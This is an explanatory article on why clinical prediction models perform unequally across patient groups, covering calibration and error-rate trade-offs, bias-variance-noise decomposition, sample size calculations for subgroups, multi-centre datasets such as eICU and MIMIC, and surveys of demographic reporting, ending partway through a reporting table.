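# Unequal performance of medical prediction models across patient groups, and what multi-centre data does about it

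## Clinical prediction models and unequal performance between patient groups

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient and returns the probability of a medical outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate whether something will happen within a set time, such as death during a hospital stay. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models, lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for fractures as well-known examples. Newer models use X-rays or whole hospital records as input.

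A model can predict well overall but badly for some groups of patients, such as an ethnic minority or the very old. A common explanation is that the training data included too few of these patients, and the common advice is to collect more data from more hospitals.

### How developers build, test and use a model

Developers build a prediction model from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Each record holds predictors (age, blood pressure, laboratory values, the pixels of an image) and the outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label. In logistic regression, the traditional method, the model multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A neural network has many more weights and can pick up patterns that nobody specified, but training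 still reduces the total error over the training patients, to which large groups contribute more than small ones.

A model can also fit chance patterns in its training data, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore measure its performance on patients who were not used to train it. These patients come from the same population as the training data in internal validation, and from another place, period or setting in external validation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers trained it on 5,909 patients recruited up to 2012. A later external validation used 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had cancer.

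A probability does not tell a surgeon what to do until somebody picks a threshold. For ADNEX the usual one is 10%: women at or above it are candidates for advanced surgery, women below it for conservative surgery. The number carries a judgement about harms. Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery when the tumour is malignant and H the harm of the same surgery when it is benign. For a woman with probability p, the operation is worth doing when

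pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p/(1 − p) > H/B.

A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Whoever adopts it values the benefit of a necessary operation at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one, and accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In discussions with researchers, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

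### Measures of performance

A model that uses a threshold to flag patients can make two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome who fall below the threshold, so the model misses them. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the external validation. Because only the order of the patients matters, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, although no woman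 would then reach the 10% threshold.

A prediction model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 have the outcome. A model can be calibrated over all patients and still overestimate the risk in one subgroup (patients who share an attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age group) while underestimating it in another.

A performance gap is the difference in a chosen measure between two subgroups. It is hard to interpret without knowing the measure, because two subgroups can have the same AUROC but very different calibration. Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct classifications in the group where that share is lowest. Studies define groups differently. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, grouped chest X-rays by hospital and by whether the disease was present, so one group might be all the patients with the disease at one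 hospital, regardless of sex or ethnicity.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 patients, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group. It classifies 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore 87% (8,100 + 600 = 8,700 correct answers), which is close to the majority's accuracy and does not show that the model fails four in ten minority patients. Worst-group accuracy is 60%. If a new version reaches 92% in the majority but drops to 50% in the minority, overall accuracy still rises to 87.8%.

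In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model on intensive-care records from one US hospital to predict death in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.89 over all test patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much more, from 0.61 overall to 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Unlike the AUROC, however, this measure depends on how common the outcome is. Black patients in these data died less often than average (9% against 13%), so part of the fall would appear even if the model ranked them equally well. The researchers also resampled the test patients many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. The model did significantly better for White than for Black patients, but they found no significant difference between men and women, or between White patients and Asian or Hispanic ones.

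### Calibration and equal error rates

One might want a model to be calibrated in every subgroup and also to have the same error rates in every subgroup. In general it cannot do both if the base rates differ, that is, if the outcome is more common in one subgroup than in the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this for average scores, and the core of the argument is short. If a model is calibrated in a group, the average risk it assigns there equals the group's base rate p. Write x for the average score of patients without the outcome and y for the average score of patients with it, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. Then in each group

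p = (1 − p)x + py, and so p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can roughly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are roughly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

For decisions made at a threshold, Chouldechova derived a matching identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

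FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPR), their false negative rates (FNR), or both must differ.

Error rates can differ widely between groups even when a score is perfectly calibrated in both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false-negative rate is 28.2% in the group with the higher base rate and 52.6% in the other, while the false-positive rate is higher in the first group, at 26.7% compared with 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates to about 27%. Doctors would then act on a 30% risk in the second group but not in the first, which is hard to defend if the harms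 and benefits of treatment are the same for both.

If an audit finds more missed diagnoses in one subgroup, that matters to those patients, but it does not by itself show that the model learned less about them. Showing that also requires the base rate in each group, and preferably the model's calibration in each group.

### The datasets that recur

Hospital archives are often closed to outside researchers, and much of the evidence comes from a few public collections. The main multi-centre dataset (one drawn from several hospitals or departments) is eICU. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays in intensive-care or similar units by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Researchers still build new models on these old data, as in *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke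 seizures*, published in October 2026.

MIMIC comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and has several versions. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version covering admissions from 2008 to 2019. *M3*, a 2026 paper on tools for querying the data, reports 94,458 intensive-care stays in the current release. The hospital does not take part in the eICU programme, so researchers can train a model on one dataset and test it on the other.

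Four chest X-ray collections turn up again and again:

- MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images from the same Boston hospital, according to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024).
- CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, as *CheXpert* (2019) reports. They come from Stanford Hospital in California.
- The NIH collection, which the US National Institutes of Health released, has 112,120 images, by the count in *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020).
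- PadChest has 168,861 images from one hospital in Alicante, Spain, taken between 2009 and 2017, as *PadChest* (2019) describes.

None of the four is a multi-centre dataset in any strong sense. Researchers who want one merge them.

### Too few patients, too small a share, or the wrong places

"Underrepresented" can mean that a dataset has too few patients from a group, that the group makes up too small a share of the dataset, or that the data come from places unlike the one where doctors will use the model. People often treat these as one problem, although they need different remedies.

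A group can make up a modest share of a dataset and still contribute many stays. In eICU, African American patients account for 21,308 stays, or 10.6% of the total. Native American patients account for 1,700, or 0.85%. If these patients died in hospital at the overall rate of about 9%, a model of hospital death would have about 150 deaths to learn from. Doubling the whole dataset with similar patients would double the number of deaths but leave the Native American share unchanged. Removing White patients would raise that share without adding information about any group. Share is also a poor guide to which group a model performs worst for. In the mortality data of Roller and colleagues, the model performed worse for Black patients, who made up 9% of the total, than for Asian patients, who made up 2%, though the result for the Asian group is uncertain because the group is so small.

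Adding patients from the same places may not improve a model's performance in a place missing from its training data. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) cites APACHE III-j, a model developed on US intensive-care patients. It overestimated the risk of death more than twofold in Japanese intensive-care patients, and improved after researchers recalibrated it with Japanese data. Including more Asian American patients in the training set would have given the developers little information about whom Japanese units admit or how they treat them.

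### How hospitals differ

Site heterogeneity means differences between hospitals, departments or clinics in their patients, equipment, recording habits, treatments and outcome rates. Some of these differences are simply in what gets recorded. In eICU, 56 of the 208 hospitals have no data in the drug infusion table, and about nine in ten have none in the microbiology table, which staff had to fill in by hand. A missing microbiology result may mean that nobody took a culture or that nobody entered the result.

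Heterogeneity matters for prediction because it produces distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If X is a patient's features and Y is the outcome, their joint probability is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), and either factor can change.

A shift in patient features changes P(X), the distribution of those features, but not the risk for a patient with given features. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model developed on adults and then used on children. This shift would do no harm with unlimited data and some overlap between the populations, but a model developed on limited data is most accurate for the kinds of patient most common in that data. In imaging, a new scanner can have the same effect because it changes the pixels but not the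 disease.

A shift in base rates means that the outcome itself is more or less common. The chest X-ray collections show how far apart hospitals can be. These are the shares of frontal images with each label, as Compton and colleagues counted them:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
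| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

In the simplest case, every patient's odds of the outcome are higher or lower by the same factor than in the setting where the model was developed. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so its AUROC does not drop, but it is miscalibrated because its predicted risks are all too low or all too high.

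The link between features and outcome, P(Y | X), can also change with how hospitals treat patients or label data. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 paper on bedside monitoring, gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier and more aggressively, so patients with the same vital signs deteriorate less often there. Similarly, two hospitals with different rules for labelling images will attach different labels to the same image, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls annotation shift.

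Two subgroups within one hospital can also differ in any of these ways. For instance, a blood test may predict the outcome less well in women than in men.

### The case for large multi-centre datasets

In *Bias in medical AI*, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) strongly endorse the common advice to build large, diverse datasets through collaboration between institutions and countries. After discussing statistical corrections for imbalanced data, they call such datasets "the most powerful solution for sample size biases". They argue that these datasets can capture variation within patient groups as well as between them. They also note that more than half of published clinical AI models use data from the United States or China, which leaves out most of the world's hospitals.

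Combining data from several hospitals also has practical advantages. A single hospital may never treat enough patients from a small group, and merging records is then the obvious way to reach a usable number. Elayan and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that related data from elsewhere might help a hospital or country whose own dataset is small. In *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025) ask above all that training data represent the people the model will serve. More sites can bring in patients whom one site never sees. Data from many hospitals also allow a better test, because developers can train a model on some hospitals and check it on the others.

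Compton and colleagues also note that adding data sources is often suggested as a way to make models work in new settings. They dispute this, because a model trained on merged data may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. A testable version of the claim is that a model trained on the merged records of many hospitals will predict better than a single-hospital model for the patient groups on which the single-hospital model performs poorly.

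## Statistical theory: why small groups get less reliable predictions

A model may predict badly for a group because it learned from too few of the group's patients, because the recorded features carry little information about these patients' outcomes, or because it is too simple to fit those outcomes. More patients will not help much in the last two cases. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into parts by cause. Their analysis suggests that merging the records of many hospitals could reduce the part that comes from having too few patients.

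### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a hospital could collect its training data over and over, each time with the same number of new patients from the same population, and train a fresh model each time. For any given patient, these models would make somewhat different predictions. Their average is the main prediction. The optimal prediction is the best one that anybody could make from the recorded features with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues define the parts of the error as follows:

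- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results can have different outcomes, and a model that uses only those features cannot tell them apart.
- Bias is the distance between the optimal prediction and the main prediction. (This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.) It arises when the model is too simple, for instance when it treats risk as rising steadily with age although in one group it climbs only after 70.
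- Variance is the scatter of the individual models' predictions around the main prediction. It is large when swapping a few training patients for others would change the result.

Suppose a patient's true risk of dying is 20%, and five models, standing in for all the possible ones, predict 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. With death coded as 1 and survival as 0, the noise, measured as squared error, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The main prediction is 25%, so the bias is 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance, the mean squared distance from 25%, is 0.005. The expected squared error is the sum of the three, 0.1675. Nearly all of it is noise, although some of these models are badly wrong about the patient's risk.

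Averaging over all patients in a group gives the group's expected error:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Write N, B and V for these averages and number the groups 0 and 1. The expected gap between the groups is then

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The absolute value applies to the whole sum, so the differences can offset one another. A group with noisier outcomes but less variance may end up with the same error as the other group. For yes-or-no classifications the formula still holds, but its terms are weighted. For example, variance has a negative weight for patients on whom most of the models disagree with the optimal classification, because some of the varying predictions then happen to be right.

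Training on more patients reduces variance. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting them specifically from the group with the larger variance, which may have a smaller sample or more varied features. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, such as one that allows the effect of age to be nonlinear or to differ between men and women. Such a model usually has more variance, so it needs more patients too. To reduce noise, hospitals have to measure something new. If a blood test predicts an outcome less well in women than in men, adding a second test might remove the difference, but adding more women's records with the same test will not.

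Developers can estimate a model's variance by retraining it on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to separate when there are many features, and no method can guarantee a good estimate of the noise without assumptions about the data. Comparing two models on the same patients is easier because the noise is the same for both.

### When noise differs between groups

Chen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that when groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal model. For the gap to be zero, the differences in bias and variance must cancel the difference in noise. The optimal model has neither bias nor variance, so a model with no gap must have more of at least one.

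Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 5% in one group and 12% in another. More data can bring a suitable model close to those rates, leaving a gap of about seven points. Closing that gap without measuring more about each patient means making avoidable errors in the first group. Some fairness methods do this by randomising some predictions until the error rates match. Chen and colleagues consider this ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

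Noise also depends on the base rate. If only a patient's group is known, the noise in squared error is p(1 − p), where p is the group's death rate. That is 0.09 at a death rate of 10% and 0.16 at 20%. A group with a higher death rate will therefore often show a larger error, even if the model has learned the group's risks perfectly.

### Predicting deaths from intensive-care notes

Chen and colleagues applied their analysis to 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston intensive-care data. They trained a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words in the notes that staff wrote during the first 48 hours of each stay. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.81.

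White patients made up 71% of the data. There were 2,327 Black, 832 Hispanic and 583 Asian patients, and 3,761 in a group labelled "Other". The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for the "Other" group, so sample size doesn't fully explain the differences. If it did, the error would have been lowest for White patients and highest for Asian patients.

These two groups also had the lowest and highest death rates, 10.3% and 18.4%, which probably accounts for part of the difference. A model that predicted survival for everybody would be wrong for those percentages of patients. But death rates cannot explain all of the difference, because the errors for Black and Hispanic patients were very different although their death rates were nearly the same (10.9% and 10.3%).

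The researchers retrained the model on increasingly large samples to test whether more data would help. The error fell in every group, and some of the gaps narrowed. They then sorted the notes by topic, based on which words tend to occur together. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% in the Hispanic group to 30% in the "Other" group. Retraining suggested that more notes of the same kind would not help these patients much, so the researchers recommended adding new features, such as structured laboratory results and a more detailed history. The exact percentages are uncertain because cancer patients were only a fraction of the 832 Hispanic and 583 Asian patients.

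The same paper gives two non-medical examples of gaps with different causes. In one, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The researchers estimated that the lowest achievable error was almost the same for male and female authors, so they expected more reviews of women's books to remove the gap. In the other, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Raising the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference in false-negative rates between men and women by 40%. But the researchers estimated that a difference of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

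### Learning curves for each group

These estimates came from learning curves, which show how error falls as the training data grow. Chen and colleagues assume that, beyond some minimum size, each group's error follows

error = α · n^(−β) + δ.

Here n is the number of training patients from the group, α sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and β sets how fast that error falls as n grows. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, due to noise and any bias. Researchers have found curves of this shape for many kinds of model, including neural networks.

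In an invented example, α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10 in both groups, and the training data contain 9,000 patients from one group and 1,000 from the other. The smaller group's error is 2/√1,000 + 0.10, or 16.3%. The table compares two ways of collecting more data.

| Training data | Patients (larger group / smaller group) | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 / 1,000 | 12.1% | 16.3% | 4.2 points |
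| Ten times as many, same mix | 90,000 / 10,000 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 1.3 points |
| Additional patients from the smaller group only | 9,000 / 10,000 | 12.1% | 12.0% | 0.1 points |

Collecting data from 90,000 more patients in the original proportions improves predictions for both groups but leaves a gap of 1.3 points between them. Adding 9,000 patients from the smaller group alone nearly closes the gap but does not improve predictions for the larger group.

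Raising the smaller group's floor to 0.15 makes the original gap 9.2 points, and ten times the data at the same mix reduces it to 6.3. No amount of data at this mix brings the gap below 5 points. The gap could fall further only if the smaller group supplied more patients than the larger one, but the larger group's error would then stay further above its own floor, which is the trade-off in Proposition 1.

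At realistic sample sizes, the first term of such a curve often dominates, so small errors in fitting the curve lead to large errors in δ. Chen and colleagues show this with simulated data whose true noise they knew. Two groups' curves can also cross, so the gap between the groups may close as the data grow and then open again in the other direction.

The equation also includes only a group's own patients, although a shared model is trained on everyone. When the researchers trained a separate model for each group, errors rose in both groups because each model had less data. How much a group gains from other groups' patients depends on what the groups have in common, so the best way to divide a fixed sample does too.

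### How precise is one patient's prediction?

Before collecting data for a logistic regression, medical statisticians usually choose a minimum number of patients that should give a precise estimate of the overall risk and little overfitting in the population as a whole. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show that a dataset can meet this minimum and still give very uncertain predictions for individual patients. They calculate the variance part of each patient's prediction error, which is the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample.

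In logistic regression the log odds of the outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted sum of the patient's features. Write x for the row of features (starting with a 1 for the intercept) and b for the estimated weights, or coefficients. The variance of the coefficients is

var(b) = (1/n) × I⁻¹,

where n is the number of training patients and I is the unit information matrix. This matrix measures how much one average patient contributes to the estimates. It is the average of p(1 − p)x′x over the population, where x′ is x written as a column. Patients with a risk near 50% contribute most through the factor p(1 − p), while patients whose outcome is almost certain contribute little. For a new patient with features x it follows that

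var(log odds) = (1/n) × x I⁻¹ x′.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the predicted log odds, and converting its ends to probabilities gives the interval for the patient's risk. The sample size appears in the formula only as the divisor of x I⁻¹ x′, which depends on the patient and is large when few people in the population have a similar combination of features.

In the simplest case, group membership is the only predictor. If the group makes up a share q of the training data and its risk is p, the variance becomes 1/(nqp(1 − p)), where nq is the number of patients from the group. With 1,000 training patients, 900 from one group and 100 from the other, and a risk of 20% in both, the 95% interval runs from 17.5% to 22.7% in the larger group and from 13.3% to 29.0% in the smaller one. The smaller group's interval is three times as wide because the group has a ninth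 as many patients, and the width shrinks with the square root of the number of patients.

The disadvantage is usually smaller in a model with more predictors. If the model assumes that age has the same effect in every group, data from all groups contribute to the estimate of that effect. Only the coefficient for group membership depends mainly on data from the small group.

### The calculation in five steps

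Riley and colleagues turn the formula into a procedure that developers can follow before they train anything:

1. Choose the core predictors, which any sensible model for the outcome would include. Add characteristics such as sex or ethnicity if precision in those subgroups matters.
2. Describe how the predictors occur together in the target population. An existing dataset shows this directly. Otherwise developers can use a synthetic copy of someone else's data, or simulate patients from published summaries.
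3. Specify a core model that gives each patient's assumed true risk. A published model is best. Failing that, developers state the overall risk and AUROC they expect, choose relative weights for the predictors, and adjust the intercept and a common multiplier until the model matches both figures.
4. Calculate the unit information matrix by averaging over the patients from step 2, using their risks from step 3.
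5. Enter a sample size and obtain an interval for every patient, or enter the widest acceptable interval and solve for the sample size.

One example is a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes. It has three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. With the usual minimum sample of 453 participants, the interval around a predicted risk is 8 percentage points wide on average. But for one rare combination of signs, with a true risk of 49%, the interval runs from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 points or less would take 9,126 participants.

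Whether a larger sample is worth the effort depends on the risk at which doctors would treat. If they offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, every value in an interval from 28% to 70% leads to the same decision, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 participants adequate. With a treatment threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224 participants, mainly to narrow the intervals for people whose true risk is 13%.

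### Kidney injury in four ethnic groups

A model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care within 48 hours is the example most relevant to underrepresentation. The data again come from MIMIC-III and cover 20,413 patients, of whom 17% had the outcome. For a model with nine predictors, none of which is ethnicity, the usual minimum sample size is 511 participants. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 White patients but only 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. Even so, the average interval is 0.17 wide for both White and Asian patients, because none of the model's coefficients is specific to one ethnic group.

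Adding ethnicity to the model raises the minimum to 795 participants. The intervals now differ a great deal:

| Group | Mean width of the 95% interval | Mean probability of misclassification at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.13 | 10% |
| Black | 0.24 | 13% |
| Hispanic | 0.29 | 16% |
| Asian | 0.35 | 19% |

A patient is misclassified here if their estimated and true risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The average interval width over all patients is 0.17, which obscures the wider intervals in other ethnic groups because most patients are White. Part of the contrast arises because Riley and colleagues assumed that every other ethnic group had a higher risk than White patients, and for the same number of patients an interval is wider at a risk of 30% than at 10%.

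Leaving ethnicity out makes the intervals equal but may not improve the predictions. If ethnicity carries information about risk that the other predictors miss, a model without it will predict too high a risk for some groups and too low a risk for others. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the developers have reduced variance but added bias, which data from more patients will not remove.

The width of the intervals shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The intervals for Asian patients are about 2.7 times as wide as those for White patients (0.35 versus 0.13), so matching the precision that White patients already have would take roughly seven times the sample, the square of that ratio. At the same ethnic mix, the developers would need about 5,800 patients instead of 795. About 3,600 of the 5,000 additional patients would be White and only about 125 would be Asian. The intervals for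 White patients would also shrink, to about 0.05, so the ratio between the groups would not change.

The square-root rule is exact for log odds but only approximate for probabilities. In the foot-ulcer example, it would give about 8,000 participants instead of 9,126.

In the full dataset of 20,413 patients, the same rule gives an average width of about 0.07 for Asian patients and 0.03 for White patients. Riley and colleagues therefore see much less reason for concern about fairness at that size. A large enough dataset can make predictions precise enough for a minority group even when that group makes up only 2% of the patients.

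A second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) covers outcomes that occur over time, such as the return of a cancer. It examines a breast-cancer model with 920 participants, about a quarter of them premenopausal. The average interval is only slightly wider for premenopausal women than for postmenopausal women (0.14 and 0.13), so being in the minority need not matter much if the minority is large enough. For smaller groups, the paper suggests recruiting more patients than the group's share of the population would supply, then recalibrating the model so that its overall risk is right again. This extra recruitment is the targeted collection in the third row of the learning-curve table.

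### Measured quantities and machine learning

*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Whittle, Riley and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to outcomes measured on a scale. Its example predicts how much air a child can blow out in one second from age, height and sex. The usual minimum sample size is 237 children, but the study would need 694 for every child's expected value to have an interval no wider than 0.3 litres.

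These intervals are for the average among children of the same age, height and sex. The interval for one child's actual measurement is much wider, at about 1.63 litres with 654 children in the training data, and it would still be 1.63 litres to two decimal places with 100 million. The remaining uncertainty is noise, and in such cases Whittle and colleagues advise looking for better predictors. If the imprecision affects only one subgroup and comes from small numbers, developers can recruit more people from that subgroup, simplify the model, or restrict the model to patients for whom it is precise enough.

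No such formula exists for most machine-learning methods, so researchers use simulation. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) start with a reference model that they treat as the truth and use it to generate outcomes for a large artificial population. They draw a training sample of the planned size, train a model on it and test it on the population. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the predictions vary and how far they are from the true risks.

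They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, using nine predictors and data from 456 women. Besides logistic regression, they tried random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the errors of earlier ones. The reference model had an AUROC of 0.76.

| Method | Mean width of the 95% interval | Mean distance from the true risk | AUROC |
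|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The shallow forest has the narrowest intervals, but its predictions are further from the truth than those of logistic regression. Its errors are much the same whichever women are in the training sample. This kind of error is called bias. The comparison favours logistic regression because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic model. Riley and colleagues (2026) add that reliable predictions for every subgroup may require the largest samples.

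*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the available methods on three planned models and found that the recommended sample sizes differed widely. For a model with ten predictors and an outcome in 6.3% of patients, the recommended sample for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000, depending on the method and the target. Across the three cases, machine-learning models needed on average five to ten times as many patients as logistic regression. A minority group may already be too small for logistic regression, and is even less likely to have enough patients for machine learning.

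Many of these sample size recommendations also describe only average performance. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, point out that a developer has just one training dataset, and models from different datasets of the recommended size can perform very differently. They propose choosing a sample large enough to give, say, an 80% chance of acceptable performance. Shamsutdinova and colleagues use the same idea in pmsims, a free program that runs such simulations for any type of model.

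### What the calculations assume

Riley and colleagues' formula relies on large-sample theory, which is least accurate when there are few patients or outcomes, yet small groups are the reason for using it. A sample of 795 from the kidney-injury data would include about 20 Asian patients, and only three or four of them would have kidney injury at the overall rate. The width of 0.35 is therefore approximate.

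The formula also assumes that the model has the right form. Suppose high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, signals more danger in one ethnic group than in another, but the model has a single coefficient for everybody. With enough data, the estimate of that coefficient will be very precise, but the predictions will still be wrong for at least one group. Neither method addresses errors in the recorded outcome. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in the labels, so their analysis measures each group's error against the outcome the hospital recorded.

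The most important assumption for multi-centre data is that all patients come from one population. According to Pavlou and colleagues, the calculation is valid only if the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. Merging records from several hospitals increases n, so the formula gives narrower intervals even if the hospitals differ. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that even the newest simulation tools do not readily handle patients clustered within hospitals. Patients from the same hospital tend to be alike, so a thousand of them usually provide less information than a thousand independent patients.

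More data from a different population can therefore narrow the interval around a prediction without making the prediction more accurate. APACHE III-j would still have overestimated deaths in Japan if it had been developed on ten times as many American patients.

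## Surveys of datasets: who is in them and what developers report

The calculations above start from the number of training patients in each group, but published papers often omit it. Reviewers studying who is in medical datasets therefore have to rely on what papers do report, which is usually where the data came from and sometimes the patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

### Where the data come from

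Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, summarise an early count of which US states supplied patient data. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for articles from 2015 to 2019 and found 74 in which researchers had trained a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) on US patients for a diagnostic task, such as reading a scan. In 56 of these studies, they could trace at least some of the patients to a particular state. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania came next with five, and 34 states did not appear. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the summary, 71% of the 56 studies used data from at least one of the three leading states, and about 60% used data only from those states.

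The 71% somewhat overstates the concentration because it leaves out the 18 studies that used only datasets spanning several states. Of all 74 studies, about 40 (54%) demonstrably used data from one of the three states, which together have about a fifth of the US population. The count also gives every study the same weight, however many patients it had.

More recent reviews cover the whole world. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, examined 390 studies of AI models whose output clinicians use directly in patient care. (Their tables add up to 396, so the percentages here use that total.) China, Taiwan and Hong Kong supplied 32% of the studies, the European Union 22%, the United States 18%, Japan and Korea 11%, South America 3%, and India and Pakistan 2%. The reviewers warn that their sample underrepresents studies from Africa and the Middle East and overrepresents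 those from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The pattern is similar in studies that evaluate AI models in real clinical use. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers 171 such studies with 209,772 patients. Forty-seven of the patient groups came from China and 31 from the United States, mostly from affluent regions or cities. Only seven studies, with 2,031 patients in total, recruited in more than one country. High-income countries accounted for 62% of the groups, upper-middle-income countries for 33%, lower-middle-income countries for 5% and low-income countries for none.

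These counts don't measure how well a model works. Kaushal and colleagues argue that patients in California, Massachusetts and New York differ from other Americans in income, ethnicity, diet and exposure to chemicals, so models trained on them may not suit other regions. That is a reason to expect worse predictions elsewhere, but a model trained in Boston may still predict well in Wyoming, one of the 34 absent states, and only testing it there would show whether it does.

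### Sex, age and ethnicity

Otokiti and colleagues also checked whether each study gave the gender and ethnicity of its training patients. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* did much the same for papers published in highly cited eye-disease journals from 2020 to 2023. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of commercial radiology products and counted the patients in the test data instead of the training data. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* cites an earlier count of public chest X-ray datasets.

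| Survey | What the reviewers checked | Sex or gender given | Race or ethnicity given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otokiti and colleagues, worldwide | Training data in 396 studies | 69% | 15% |
| Otokiti and colleagues, US only | Training data in 70 studies | 77% | 56% |
| *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* | Patients in ophthalmology studies | 59% | 36% |
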